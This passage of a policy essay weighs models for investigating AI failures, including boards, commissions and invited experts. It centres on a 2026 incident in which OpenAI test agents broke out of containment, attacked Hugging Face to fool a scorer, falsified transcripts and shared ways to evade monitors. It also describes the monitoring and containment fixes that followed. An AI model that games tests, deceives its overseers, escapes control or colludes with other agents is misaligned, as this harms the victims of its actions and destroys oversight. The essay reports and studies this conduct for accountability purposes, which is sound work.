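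The part-time arrangement gave the government skills it could hardly have hired, but it also put competitors of a company under review on the board. The deputy chair, Heather Adkins, worked for Google, so someone else filled that role when the board reviewed Microsoft. The board couldn't compel anyone to give evidence, and it didn't fully control its agenda. Biden's order told it to begin with the SolarWinds attack, in which Russian hackers had broken into federal agencies, but DHS gave it a different subject and it never reviewed SolarWinds.

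It completed three reviews:

- Log4Shell, a dangerous flaw in a piece of free software that companies around the world had built into their products (2022).
- Lapsus$, a loose group of hackers, several of them teenagers, who got into large companies by methods such as tricking staff (2023).
- The theft of US officials' emails from Microsoft's Exchange Online service by hackers linked to China (2024), in which the board sharply criticised Microsoft's security culture.

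Microsoft cooperated with the third review, so a board without subpoena power can get enough evidence for a harsh report. But Microsoft sells a lot of software to the federal government, and an AI company with fewer government customers might feel freer to refuse.

DHS recognised some of these weaknesses. In *A Bill to Establish the Cyber Safety Review Board* (2023), it asked Congress to put the board into law. It also wanted the board to have limited subpoena power, but the board would still have been part of DHS. The Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's *The Cyber Safety Review Board* (2024) records a hearing on the board's future. Congress didn't pass the proposal.

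The board was investigating Salt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking group that had broken into American telephone companies, when its members lost their positions. On 20 January 2025, the first day of the new Trump administration, the acting head of DHS issued a memo ending the membership of all the department's advisory committees. Defense One's *DHS guts cyber review board as Trump moves against ‘misuse of resources’* (2025) reports that the stated reason was to stop the misuse of resources. Gizmodo noted that the department invited the departing members to reapply.

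In a letter nine days later, the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee (2025) said that the removals had significantly affected the Salt Typhoon investigation. In *DHS Axes All Advisory Committee Members* (2025), a former adviser to the department called the decision political and predicted that future committees would tell the President what he wanted to hear. There is no public sign that DHS has since appointed new members or finished the review. In practice the board has stopped working, and lawmakers have proposed new bodies.

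A board's permanence depends on its legal basis. The Cyber Safety Review Board depended on an executive order and a secretary's appointments, so one memo was enough to remove all its members. An act of Congress gives a board more protection, although members can still lose their seats. President Trump removed the NTSB's vice-chair, Alvin Brown, in May 2025, before his term ended. The NTSB still adopted 18% more reports that year than the year before, because it had other members, its own staff and a legal duty to continue.

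### Two bills from 2026

Two bills introduced in Congress in the autumn of 2026 would create a new board. Senator Ed Markey, a Democrat from Massachusetts, introduced the first on 24 September in response to that year's hacks by AI agents. The proposed Cybersecurity and AI Board of Investigations would employ engineers, malware analysts and digital forensics experts, and would coordinate with the Secretary of Commerce, according to *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks* (Johnson, 2026).

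| | NTSB | Cyber Safety Review Board | Markey's proposed board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Act of Congress | Executive order | Act of Congress, if passed |
| Members | Five, nominated by the President and confirmed by the Senate | Officials and outside experts, appointed by DHS | Five, nominated by the President and confirmed by the Senate |
| Power to compel evidence | Yes | No | Yes, including witnesses |
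| What it investigates | All civil aviation accidents and significant accidents in other transport | Significant cyber incidents | Hacks by AI agents that affect federal systems or critical infrastructure, and near misses |
| Decides legal fault | No | No | No |

Markey's board would fix the Cyber Safety Review Board's most obvious weaknesses. Its members would have the same terms and party limits as the NTSB's, and a cabinet secretary couldn't dismiss them all with a memo. The board could also examine weaknesses in the AI supply chain and gaps in federal regulation, which would let it investigate the government's own part in a failure, as the NTSB did when it examined Arizona's oversight of Uber.

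The trigger looks too narrow. In June 2026, OpenAI's agents breached a statistics portal used by Australia's benefits agency, Services Australia. OpenAI learned of the breach in August but, according to Australia's prime minister, notified the government only on 10 September, by writing to a general email inbox. The portal is not an American federal system or, on most readings, American critical infrastructure, so the breach may not qualify. The same doubt applies to the incident at Hugging Face, a private company. The board might be able to investigate such cases as near misses or through its supply-chain work, but it would be simpler to base the trigger on what the AI system did, regardless of who owned the computers it broke into.

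The delay in Australia also suggests that prompt reporting matters as much as subpoena power, because investigators can't start until they know about an incident. The NTSB can start within hours because airlines must report accidents immediately. An AI board would need a similar duty on developers and deployers, with a deadline that runs from when they first suspect a breach.

*Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported the second bill on 18 November, during a series of technology outages. Lawmakers were also proposing safeguards for the federal government's own AI agents and closer coordination between technology providers and the government's cybersecurity agency, CISA. Support from both parties improves the bill's chances of passing, but the Cyber Safety Review Board's history suggests judging it mainly by whether the new board could compel evidence,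 choose its own cases and survive a change of administration.

Neither bill has become law, and little time remains to pass them before this Congress ends in early January 2027. After that, their sponsors would have to introduce them again. Starks (2026), in *What Democratic control of Congress means for cybersecurity*, reports that Democrats will control both chambers from then. That helps Markey's proposal, but it would still need President Trump's signature or enough Republican votes to override a veto. White, in *US House subcommittee weighs AI policy options amid growing cyber incidents*, reports that some members at the House hearing in December thought existing laws might be enough. Those laws may well let regulators punish a company after a hack, but that power doesn't make anyone responsible for explaining the hack.

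### Do people speak more freely?

The best evidence on candour comes from near misses in aviation. In December 1974 a TWA airliner flew into a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board, after its crew misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly escaped. They reported it to United's safety programme, which warned the airline's other pilots, but the warning never reached TWA.

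The Federal Aviation Administration responded in 1975 with a national reporting scheme that offered pilots limited immunity. Pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could take away their licences, so in 1976 NASA, which had no power over them, took over collecting the reports. NASA removes names before sharing what it learns, and the scheme still runs today. Pilots seem to have cared less about the promise of immunity than about who made it. An AI company's staff might likewise tell an independent board things they wouldn't tell a regulator that could fine their employer.

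But reporting a near miss is easier than explaining a death, and investigators need people to talk after disasters too. In 2024 the NTSB's chair, Jennifer Homendy, struggled to find out which Boeing workers had opened and closed the panel on the Alaska Airlines aircraft. She told senators that the board wanted to talk to the workers, not punish them, and she feared that focusing on their names would discourage others from coming forward. Her fear is reasonable and comes from experience, but it doesn't measure how much people hold back.

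England has written the protection into law. Its Health Services Safety Investigations Body investigates risks to patients and can require people to answer questions. The Health and Care Act 2022 forbids it to disclose what they say, except in limited circumstances. An employer or professional regulator who wants the material must persuade the High Court that the interests of justice outweigh the harm to future investigations. The body has launched an investigation into hospitals' use of ambient voice technology, AI software that listens to consultations and drafts the notes (Taylor, 2026, *Our response to the National Commission's recommendations*).

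When interviews are protected, a bereaved family can read the investigators' conclusions but can't check them against what the staff said. Protected interviews also depend on staff trusting the body that promises the protection. In 2025 Penny Dash's review for the government recommended moving the investigator into the Care Quality Commission, which regulates hospitals. The legal protection could survive such a move, but nurses and doctors might reasonably wonder whether the investigator was still separate from the regulator.

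In the Uber case, investigators got the timing of the braking from the car's data and Vasquez's behaviour from video and phone records, but they needed people to explain why Uber had removed the second operator and how managers had weighed the risk. An AI board would likewise need candid interviews mainly to learn the reasons for decisions. An AI law could therefore protect what employees say in interviews while leaving the company's logs and documents open to regulators and courts.

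### Blame in two intelligence inquiries

The Agranat Commission is a hard test for the no-blame view because it blamed people by name. Its first report on the surprise attack by Egypt and Syria, published in April 1974, recommended removing the army's chief of staff, David Elazar, and the head of military intelligence, Eli Zeira. It also recommended moving three other intelligence officers out of their posts and suspending the general in charge of the southern front.

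The commission did not recommend action against Prime Minister Golda Meir or the defence minister, Moshe Dayan. It held that ministers' political responsibility was a matter for parliament and the voters, and that Dayan had acted reasonably on the generals' advice. Many Israelis were furious that soldiers lost their careers while the ministers above them stayed. Protests had begun before the report. Meir announced her resignation within two weeks of its release, and Dayan was not in the next government.

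Supporters of no-blame inquiries see the report as a warning. Its verdicts on individuals dominated the public argument, and some of those it criticised disputed them for years. Elazar protested that he had no proper chance to answer the accusations. Zeira later published a book defending his record. A report without verdicts might have kept attention on the flawed assumption behind the surprise, that Egypt wouldn't attack until it had aircraft that could strike deep inside Israel.

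People who favour accountability draw the opposite lesson. They think the public objected because the commission stopped at the generals, and that a report naming nobody would have made people angrier. They can also point out that the commission got the truth despite the threat to careers. It learned that Binyamin Siman-Tov, a junior intelligence officer, had warned days before the war that Egypt's military exercise might be cover for an attack, and that a superior had not passed the warning on. Israeli law stops courts from using what witnesses tell such a commission, except to prosecute them for false testimony, but the witnesses' jobs were still at risk. This is only one case, and nobody knows what else the witnesses might have admitted, but it counts against the stronger claim that investigators can't get at the truth if careers depend on the findings.

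The CIA's experience after 9/11 was almost the reverse. Congress's inquiry into the attacks asked the agency's inspector general, John Helgerson, to determine whether any employees should be held accountable. His team, which finished its report in 2005, found serious management failures, but no lawbreaking and no single error whose correction would have prevented the attacks. One of the failures involved two al-Qaeda members who later became hijackers. Although 50 to 60 people at the CIA had read messages about them, the agency failed to put them on a watchlist in time or make sure that the FBI knew about them.

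Helgerson asked the CIA to set up an accountability board to review the performance of several officials, including the former director, George Tenet, but didn't recommend specific punishments. The new director, Porter Goss, refused to set up the board. He argued that singling people out would teach younger officers not to take risks, and noted that about half of those named had already left. Goss had helped to lead the congressional inquiry that requested the report. The CIA kept the report classified until 2007, when Congress forced the agency to release a summary. Tenet rejected the findings, pointing out that the inspector general had praised the agency's counterterrorism work shortly before the attacks.

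Supporters of no-blame boards often make Goss's argument about risk, and they can add that the report's focus on individuals gave the CIA an extra reason to hide an analysis from which other agencies could have learned. Critics think the CIA used the language of learning to protect its own senior people. The critics have the stronger case. The NTSB declines to assign fault, but it publishes its evidence and leaves regulators and courts free to act. The CIA declined to assign fault and also kept the evidence secret, so the public got neither an explanation nor accountability.

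Both outcomes depended on who had the power to decide about blame. The Agranat Commission put the ministers' political responsibility outside its task, and the head of the CIA, whose own agency was under investigation, decided whether anyone should face a review. An AI board could leave fault to others without repeating either problem if the law required a regulator or court outside the company to decide fault, and if the board had to trace decisions up to the executives who approved a release. At present the first condition would be harder to meet, because the United States has no AI regulator comparable to the Federal Aviation Administration.

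## The case for expert investigation by agreement with the company

The United States had no AI investigation board in July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's systems. The outsiders who studied the agents' recorded reasoning were three researchers OpenAI had invited. Supporters of this arrangement can argue that it is more than a stopgap, because a commission or a board might start later and learn less.

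Speed matters because models and logs may be lost during a long delay, and engineers forget why they made a choice. OpenAI disclosed the incident on 21 July and agreed terms with the researchers on 29 July. The researchers published their report on 26 August. The United States took more than 14 months just to create the 9/11 Commission. The NTSB starts investigations faster, but it has had decades to build its staff and powers.

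Few people could investigate a serious AI failure. The record of one agent's activity can run to millions of tokens (the fragments of text that models process), and someone who hasn't studied how agents cheat on tests may not know which lines matter. Many of the people with this knowledge work for AI companies or a handful of research groups.

Supporters also expect a company to be more open with investigators it trusts. A subpoena produces the documents a lawyer knows to ask for, but an engineer who trusts the investigator can mention a file no lawyer has heard of, or explain that a colleague assembled a dataset in a misleading way. If companies come to fear outside investigators, they may stop inviting them, or stop disclosing incidents that nobody else has noticed.

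### The July 2026 incident

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could carry out cyberattacks, using a set of tasks called ExploitGym. The agents were supposed to work separately and without open access to the internet, but about 1,200 of them exchanged messages on an improvised message board, some got out of the test environment, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face. Between 11 and 13 July they obtained passwords and other credentials, some internal data and four private code repositories. Most ran on an unreleased research model, and the rest used the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol, with its usual safeguards reduced for the test. On 16 July Hugging Face announced that it had suffered a break-in, but OpenAI did not find evidence that its own agents were involved until 20 July. By then Hugging Face had already contacted the FBI, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face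 incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

### The terms of the investigation

OpenAI brought in METR, a nonprofit that tests whether advanced AI systems could cause catastrophes, and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group. The investigators were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra from METR and Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood's chief scientist. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), sets out the terms in detail, so readers can judge the investigation as an inquiry.

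OpenAI originally offered two days at its offices. It then invited the team back twice, which brought the total to six days. It limited the investigation to events between 26 June and 13 July, and almost all the evidence the team read dated from 7 July or later. The two sides agreed on seven questions:

1. Which models took part, and did OpenAI intend to release them?
2. What instructions did the agents have?
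3. What did the agents do, and in what order?
4. What was their reasoning, and how did it change?
5. Did they try to conceal what they were doing?
6. Did separate copies of the models work together?
7. Did the test itself contribute to the misbehaviour?

METR had already published close versions of the first six as questions that any such investigation should ask. OpenAI requested the seventh.

The terms did not allow the team to examine whether the incident belonged to a wider pattern, how training had produced the behaviour, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. They also excluded OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the damage, the company's own investigation and its planned repairs. Of Jason Beer's three questions for an inquiry, the terms covered most of what happened, part of why it happened and nothing about how to prevent a repeat.

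OpenAI gave the team about 1,300 transcripts, which recorded the agents' actions and step-by-step reasoning, and a copy of the message board, which contained more than 70,000 messages and files. The investigators also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. They could request more data but couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves. They also couldn't question the research model, which accounted for about 95% of the agents involved. OpenAI told them it had closed the model to its own researchers too.

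METR took no fee, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis, worth about $400,000. OpenAI let the team describe the general terms of the investigation and kept the right to remove any other non-public information. The investigators state at the top of their report that, except where the text notes it, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. A private version of the report quoted over 100 passages of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI limited the public version to 30, so the investigators paraphrased others. They also changed the report's structure, emphasis and tone in response to the company's comments.

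Some earlier agreements gave OpenAI more control than the 2026 terms did. When METR (2025) reviewed the company's safety tests for the open model gpt-oss, it worked under a nondisclosure agreement and had to submit its post for OpenAI's approval. The 2026 terms let OpenAI cut confidential facts, but the investigators could tell readers when a cut mattered.

### What the specialists found

In their investigation, Wijk and colleagues found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how an automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. The agents wrongly believed that the scorer would read their transcripts and fail them for cheating. Early accounts had explained the attack as an attempt to steal the test's answers, but the agents had worked out how to generate the answers within hours of setting up the message board. Hiding the answers more carefully therefore wouldn't have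 removed their reason for attacking.

Many of those agents had tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed. The ExploitGym paper estimates that 30 to 40% of its target programs have this flaw, which was unintended. The team concluded that impossible tasks had led agents to search widely for ways to cheat. It also found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts it examined, apparently to test a way of deceiving the scorer. An investigator who trusted the logs could have missed the falsification.

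The return visits gave the team better evidence as well as more time. On the first two visits the team had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had chosen by searching for signs of the break-in. That sample contained mostly cases where the failure had occurred, which is the flaw Jervis finds in most post-mortems. The investigators asked how OpenAI had chosen the transcripts and pointed out the gaps. For the third visit OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts of agents that had used the message board, whether or not they had attacked Hugging Face. The team could then see that over 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during the main attack joined in quickly.

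The team also checked whether the larger collection was complete. It picked 100 messages at random and looked for the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. From this sample, it estimated that the agents in its collection were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board, although many individual transcripts had small gaps. OpenAI had attested that the transcripts were unredacted, and the investigators saw no sign of redaction.

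This is the best evidence for the view. The specialists knew how to test the material they received, and when they explained what was wrong with it, OpenAI gave them better material. A commission with subpoena power could have demanded the larger collection, but only if someone on its staff had understood why the smaller one was misleading.

### The investigators' reliance on AI

Three researchers couldn't read 1,300 very long transcripts in six days, so they gave much of the work to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, and the researchers checked what they could by hand. Perrigo (2026) reported in *OpenAI's Models Went Rogue. Investigating Them Required More AI* that the researchers warned that relying on the agents could weaken the investigation.

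GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models involved in the attack. Wijk and colleagues found that it made mistakes they didn't catch for some time, and that it often accepted an agent's own account of its behaviour uncritically. They noticed no case of the model lying in its analysis, but weren't confident they would have detected one.

A public commission or a permanent board would face the same volume of records and would probably need AI too. But the deadline made the problem worse. The investigators thought a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the errors. Investigators with months to work could read more of the transcripts themselves and repeat the analysis with another company's model, which would at least not be reviewing the conduct of its own copies.

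### OpenAI's own report

OpenAI published its technical report on the same day. The company hired outside advisers to check its main findings. One was the cybersecurity firm CrowdStrike, which it retained to assist its lawyers. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group and a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board also reviewed the investigation and the repairs. The METR and Redwood investigation informed the report, but the three researchers didn't see the report before publication and had no mandate to confirm it. So everyone who checked OpenAI's account worked for the company, had been hired by it or sat on its foundation's board.

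Even so, the company disclosed some damaging facts. It admitted that early signals could have triggered an earlier response, and its timeline includes several:

- On 26 May agents used a flaw in an internal service to reach the internet. Around the same time, an internal team noticed an agent using a message board and instances of forbidden internet access.
- On 27 June a security tool raised an alert. Staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym test and saw that agents were using a message board, but the staff on call advised that they didn't need to stop the test.
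- On 5 July, after an outage, staff discovered that agents had taken administrator-level control of an internal service. They took it offline and made repairs, and cyber testing resumed on 7 July.
- On 19 July another alert finally led OpenAI to stop the tests.

OpenAI said that the leaders responsible for detecting incidents had not grasped the significance of the message board in early July. This resembles the CIA's failure to act in time on the messages about two future 9/11 hijackers. In both cases the organisation held the warning, but the people who needed to act on it either didn't understand it or didn't have it. Sabin (2026) made the missed warnings the main point of *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*.

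The report leaves these decisions largely unexplained. Readers don't learn what the on-call staff knew on 27 June, whether anyone wanted to stop the test, or who decided to resume testing ten days later. OpenAI said it was still reviewing how it responds to such incidents. The outside team couldn't answer these questions because its terms excluded safeguards and the company's response.

OpenAI also offered an explanation of how the behaviour arose. It had trained its models to work together using an official tool. When it reviewed its training records, it found that some models had also learned to communicate through improvised channels, and that training had reinforced this behaviour. Serious cases of unauthorised communication rose sharply during one training run that contributed to the research model. A researcher told Wijk and colleagues that the collaboration training might have been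 a cause, but the terms of their investigation didn't let them look into it, so the public has to rely on OpenAI for the most important claim about why this happened.

The company promised changes in four areas:

- Containment: stricter isolation of the systems it uses for research, with several independent barriers between agents and the internet.
- Monitoring: automated checks of agents' reasoning during training and testing, with the aim of notifying staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behaviour.
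- Training: more effort to discourage cheating and unauthorised actions, including in models that it doesn't plan to release.
- Response: clear rules about who must hear of an incident and who can stop a test.

OpenAI says its new monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. An investigator could test that claim by running the monitoring on the old transcripts, but the METR and Redwood team's terms did not include assessing the fixes.

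Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, compared OpenAI's 37-page report with the outside team's 91-page report. OpenAI's report left out the exact instructions the company had given the agents and real examples of the messages they exchanged, some of which its staff had already shown at a security conference. Hugging Face had published its own, more technical account on 29 July, with code and evidence from its systems. A victim with good records gives the public a check on the company that caused the harm, but future victims may not have such records.

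### What critics say

Peter Wildeford, an AI policy researcher, thinks that OpenAI's terms made a truly independent investigation impossible. In *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026), he compares it to a plane crash investigation in which someone has already destroyed the wreckage and the investigators have a few days to read thousands of pages of logs. The comparison is right about the lack of time but less fair about the wreckage, since OpenAI says it moved the research model into restricted storage rather than deleting it. But keeping the model helps investigators little if they can't run it, because they lose the chance to rerun the failure, which is their main advantage over intelligence inquiries.

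After the report came out, other critics wrote online that the team was far too small. They also worried that OpenAI could get the good publicity of an independent investigation without submitting to one. In *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, Jackson and Ford (2026) found the limits of the investigation more alarming than the incident. Representative Greg Casar wrote to OpenAI that the investigation's limited scope deeply concerned him.

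A more basic objection is that METR depends on good relations with AI companies. Wijk and colleagues admit that they were aware of this as they worked. They worried that a harsh experience might discourage developers from bringing in outsiders after future incidents, and they write that such considerations "impacted judgment calls we made while navigating the drafting, editing and redaction process". They stand by their main claims and conclusions, but readers cannot tell which judgment calls were affected or how the report would have read otherwise.

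David Krueger, who researches responsible AI at the University of Montreal, thinks the problem is the arrangement, not the people. He told Nolan that METR's access is "entirely at OpenAI's discretion" and that the group wants to stay on good terms with the company. He would prefer dozens of investigators, with as much time and access as they need, from organisations that aren't cultivating a relationship with the company. If METR had fallen out with OpenAI, it would have lost access to the evidence and to the staff who could explain it. The NTSB's legal powers largely protect it from that risk.

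### What came out later

The decision to exclude any wider pattern looked worse within two weeks. In early September Reuters reported that OpenAI's agents had taken over a little-used German programming wiki and used it as a message board. According to the Nightingale Collective, a group of independent researchers, agents made more than 15,000 edits there over about two months, sharing ways to cheat on tests and avoid human monitors. The activity stopped abruptly after visitors linked to OpenAI looked at the site.

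OpenAI confirmed the episode only after the Reuters story. Nolan reports that unnamed employees told Reuters they had known about it for weeks and that executives had pressured them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured employees, and argued that the industry has no standard for disclosing such behaviour. Representative Pat Ryan said that he and Casar had asked OpenAI after the July incident whether it knew of similar cases, and that the company had refused to answer.

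Two more discoveries followed. *OpenAI agents hacked a software service before the Hugging Face incident* (Moon, 2026) reported that agents had attacked RubyGems, a service for sharing software, in May. Two people familiar with the matter said OpenAI's employees learned their AI was responsible only when the Nightingale Collective found out. Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, an independent researcher in Germany, then found that agents had taken over two Hugging Face users' accounts and probed the site as early as 13 May (*OpenAI's Rogue Agents Probed Hugging Face for Weaknesses*, Claims Journal, 2026).

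OpenAI mentioned the May probing in its report, but researchers who reviewed the evidence thought the probing went further than the company had described. Wiedermann-Moeller believes that catching it could have prevented the July attack. That may be hindsight, since neither OpenAI nor the researchers found evidence that the probing led to a breach or was part of the later incident. The events of 5 July are a stronger example of a missed chance, because staff had by then seen agents in control of an internal service, and testing resumed within two days.

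These later findings weaken the claim that only invited specialists can understand an AI failure. People with no access to OpenAI found the wider pattern from traces on public websites. They couldn't read the agents' reasoning, so they couldn't have explained the motive as the METR and Redwood team did, but nobody could restrict which websites they examined.

### The defence

METR can reply that the alternative in August was no outside investigation. No American law required OpenAI to allow one. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Nolan that existing US transparency laws wouldn't cover these events. If METR had insisted on better terms, OpenAI might have published only its own report, and the public would probably still think the agents had been trying to get the answers.

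The concern about discouraging other companies is also reasonable. Wijk and colleagues think bringing in researchers early is valuable and call the exercise "an excellent precedent". OpenAI didn't have to invite them back or give them a larger set of transcripts after they criticised the first set. It also let them publish an account of the limits on their work, which is how most critics know about those limits.

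However, a precedent can also set low expectations. Another company could now offer six days, seven questions and a right to redact, and call this normal practice. The August investigation provides good evidence about what the agents did, but almost none about why people at OpenAI let the tests continue. More technical skill wouldn't have helped, because OpenAI's terms excluded that subject. The Robodebt inquiry needed sworn evidence to answer that kind of question, and OpenAI's refusal to answer two members of Congress suggests that investigators would need legal powers here too.

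### METR's call for fuller investigations

In late July, before its researchers began work at OpenAI, METR called for more than it eventually got. It wanted AI companies to record incidents of this kind systematically and to investigate the worst ones in depth, with independent researchers leading the investigations or at least reviewing them closely. The researchers would examine what drove the agents to misbehave, whether training had reinforced the behaviour, and whether the company's planned fixes would address the cause.

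METR accepts that such an investigation could take weeks or months, and suggests that a narrower one could establish the basic facts sooner. The Decoder lists the access it thinks investigators need, which is well beyond what OpenAI provided:

| What METR wants | What its team had at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| The ability to run every model involved and reproduce the behaviour | Use of GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the research model behind most of the attack |
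| Complete transcripts, or the environments needed to reconstruct incidents | About 1,300 transcripts, many with small gaps |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
| Searches of training data for similar behaviour | None, because training was out of scope |
| Weeks or months for a full investigation | Six days on site |

For the most thorough investigations, METR also suggests ablation tests, in which researchers remove part of the training data, retrain the model and see whether the behaviour changes. These tests could show whether rewarding agents for working together had led to the message boards, which nobody can establish from transcripts alone. But they would be expensive and would expose the training methods that companies guard most closely.

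The problem extends beyond OpenAI. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models for a study published in May 2026. METR documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. Some escaped their test environments, invented results or tried to hide what they had done. *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (Painter, 2026) covers patterns across the industry as well as the attack on Hugging Face. Painter, who is METR's president, testified before a Senate subcommittee on 30 September.

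METR has also agreed to investigate incidents involving Anthropic's agents. An earlier review suggests one way to make such agreements more trustworthy. When METR examined Anthropic's 2025 pilot report on the risks from its models, the company showed METR both the full and redacted drafts, and METR commented publicly on the redactions. Readers still couldn't see what Anthropic had removed, but an outsider had compared the two versions and could object. Every agreement to investigate could easily include the same condition.

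### The dismissals at OpenAI

An agreed investigation also needs employees who feel able to talk. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust" (see Associated Press, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). OpenAI said that an investigation had found they broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

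The three dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests ahead of safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was how Korbak communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three said they feared OpenAI's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

The public evidence doesn't settle who is right. A company can have good reasons to discipline employees who mishandle confidential material, even in conversations with an approved investigator. But under an informal arrangement, the company decides afterwards what its employees were allowed to say, and a researcher who has watched three colleagues lose their jobs may say less. A written agreement could reduce that risk by stating which staff may speak to the investigators and what they may share, and by sending any dispute to someone outside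 the company before anyone is dismissed.

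## The case that inquiries rarely fix what failed

Legal powers, protected witnesses and more days on site would give investigators better evidence, but four American writers on intelligence give reasons to doubt that this would lead to the right fixes. Robert Jervis argued that investigators misidentify causes because they study only failures. Richard Betts, a political scientist at Columbia University, thinks some failures are inevitable and that each remedy brings a new kind of error. Richard Posner, a federal appeals judge, argued that the 9/11 Commission recommended a reorganisation that its own account of the attacks didn't justify. Amy Zegart found that the US government ignored most of the advice it received before the attacks.

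Zegart thinks the agencies badly needed reform and couldn't manage it, while Posner thinks Congress rushed into the wrong reform.

### Studying only the failures

Governments rarely investigate forecasts that turn out to be right. In his review of the Chilcot report, Jervis wrote that if Saddam Hussein had turned out to have active weapons programmes, few people would have noticed that the intelligence agencies had been too certain, failed to examine their assumptions and exaggerated the reliability of their sources. Chilcot's team repeatedly insisted that its criticisms did not depend on hindsight. Jervis replied that the whole inquiry depended on hindsight, because Britain held it only after most people had decided that the war was a mistake.

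British and American analysts were right that Saddam had few ties to terrorists and that Iraq would be very hard to govern after him. An investigator who blames the weapons error on, say, unexamined assumptions should check whether analysts examined their assumptions any better when they were right.

Suppose an agency makes 110 forecasts and 10 of them fail. In 9 of the 10 failures, a junior analyst had objected and a superior had overruled the objection. The same thing happened in 90 of the 100 successes, but an inquiry that looked only at the failures might mistake the overruling for their cause.

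| | Forecast failed | Forecast succeeded | Share that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superior overruled an objection | 9 | 90 | 9 of 99 (9.1%) |
| No overruled objection | 1 | 10 | 1 of 11 (9.1%) |

The failure rate is the same in both rows, so knowing that an objection was overruled doesn't help predict whether a forecast will fail. If superiors had overruled objections in only 9 of the 100 successes, an overruled objection would be an excellent warning sign, because half of the forecasts with one would have failed (9 of 18), against about 1% of the others (1 of 92). But an inquiry that looks only at the ten failures would find nine overruled objections in either case, so it couldn't determine whether they were a warning sign.

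This test exposes false explanations well, but it can miss real causes. In the Uber case, Volvo's emergency braking was off on all the safe trips as well as on the night Elaine Herzberg died, so comparing that night with the safe trips would not have identified the braking as a cause. Volvo had to run simulations to show that it mattered.

Hindsight also distorts how investigators judge the people involved. *The 9/11 Commission Looks Backward*, a Washington Examiner article, applied an experiment by the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff to the 9/11 hearings. Fischhoff gave five groups the same short history of a war between British and Gurkha forces. He told each of four groups a different ending, presented as what had really happened, and told the fifth nothing about the outcome. People tended to rate the ending they had heard as more likely than the other groups did.

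Knowing about hindsight bias doesn't remove it. The 9/11 Commission began its report's chapter *Foresight—and Hindsight* by admitting that it wrote with "the benefit and the handicap of hindsight". The commissioners still had to decide, already knowing about the attacks, which of the many clues from 2001 had been important.

### Testing the "dots" against a baseline

After 9/11, people often said that intelligence agencies had failed to "connect the dots". An older phrase, from Roberta Wohlstetter's study of Pearl Harbor, is that they missed the signal in the noise. Both phrases imply that there were clues before the disaster. Kern, Gustafson and Hansen (2026), in *Leveraging data science to investigate intelligence failures*, tested whether clues were more common before a failure than in ordinary years.

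The researchers used declassified State Department cables about Iran and Afghanistan from 1973 to 1979, the year of the Iranian revolution and the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. They treated the quiet years up to the mid-1970s as successes, because the government had raised no alarm and no disaster had followed. After removing duplicates and damaged texts, they had about 45,500 cables. A language model turned each cable into a list of 1,024 numbers, so that cables with similar meanings got similar lists.

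To look for signals, the researchers picked out cables that were unlike the others from the same 90-day period. To look for connected dots, they averaged the cables in each 30-day period, measured how widely the cables varied, and searched for sudden changes. A sudden change would suggest that the reporting as a whole had moved on to something new, even if no single cable stood out.

Unusual cables were slightly more common in the first half of the period than in the second. The software flagged a 1978 report that Ayatollah Khomeini, who went on to lead the revolution, was getting arms from Libya. It also flagged reports of student unrest in Iran in 1973 and 1976 that didn't threaten the Shah. Sudden changes in the overall reporting became more frequent as the crises approached, especially in Afghanistan, but they were not exceptionally large compared with earlier ones.

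The first result supports Jervis, because an investigator who read only the cables from 1978 and 1979 would find many apparent warnings but wouldn't learn that the quiet years had at least as many. The second gives some support to people who talk about connecting the dots, because the pattern of reporting did change before the failures.

Neither result is strong. An unusual cable isn't necessarily informative, and one of the most unusual was about exporting dried apricots. The cables also don't include the CIA's secret reports. Kern and colleagues ran no tests of statistical significance, because nobody can say exactly when the successful period ended and the failure began. Two cases from the 1970s also can't show what the CIA and FBI could have worked out in 2001.

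### New errors from old remedies

In *Analysis, War, and Decision*, Betts (1978) argued that reorganisation can't prevent intelligence failures, because the evidence is ambiguous, reforms decay, and leaders often dismiss correct estimates. He accepted that investigators sometimes identify a real weakness, but thought that correcting it usually makes a different failure more likely.

An inquiry into either of two intelligence failures in the 1970s could easily have recommended the habit that caused the other. A Senate committee found that American leaders had contributed to the failure in the 1974 Cyprus crisis by concentrating on the latest raw reports at the expense of finished analysis. A year earlier, before the Yom Kippur War, people had made the opposite mistake, disregarding fresh warning signs because analysts had concluded in their finished reports that war was unlikely.

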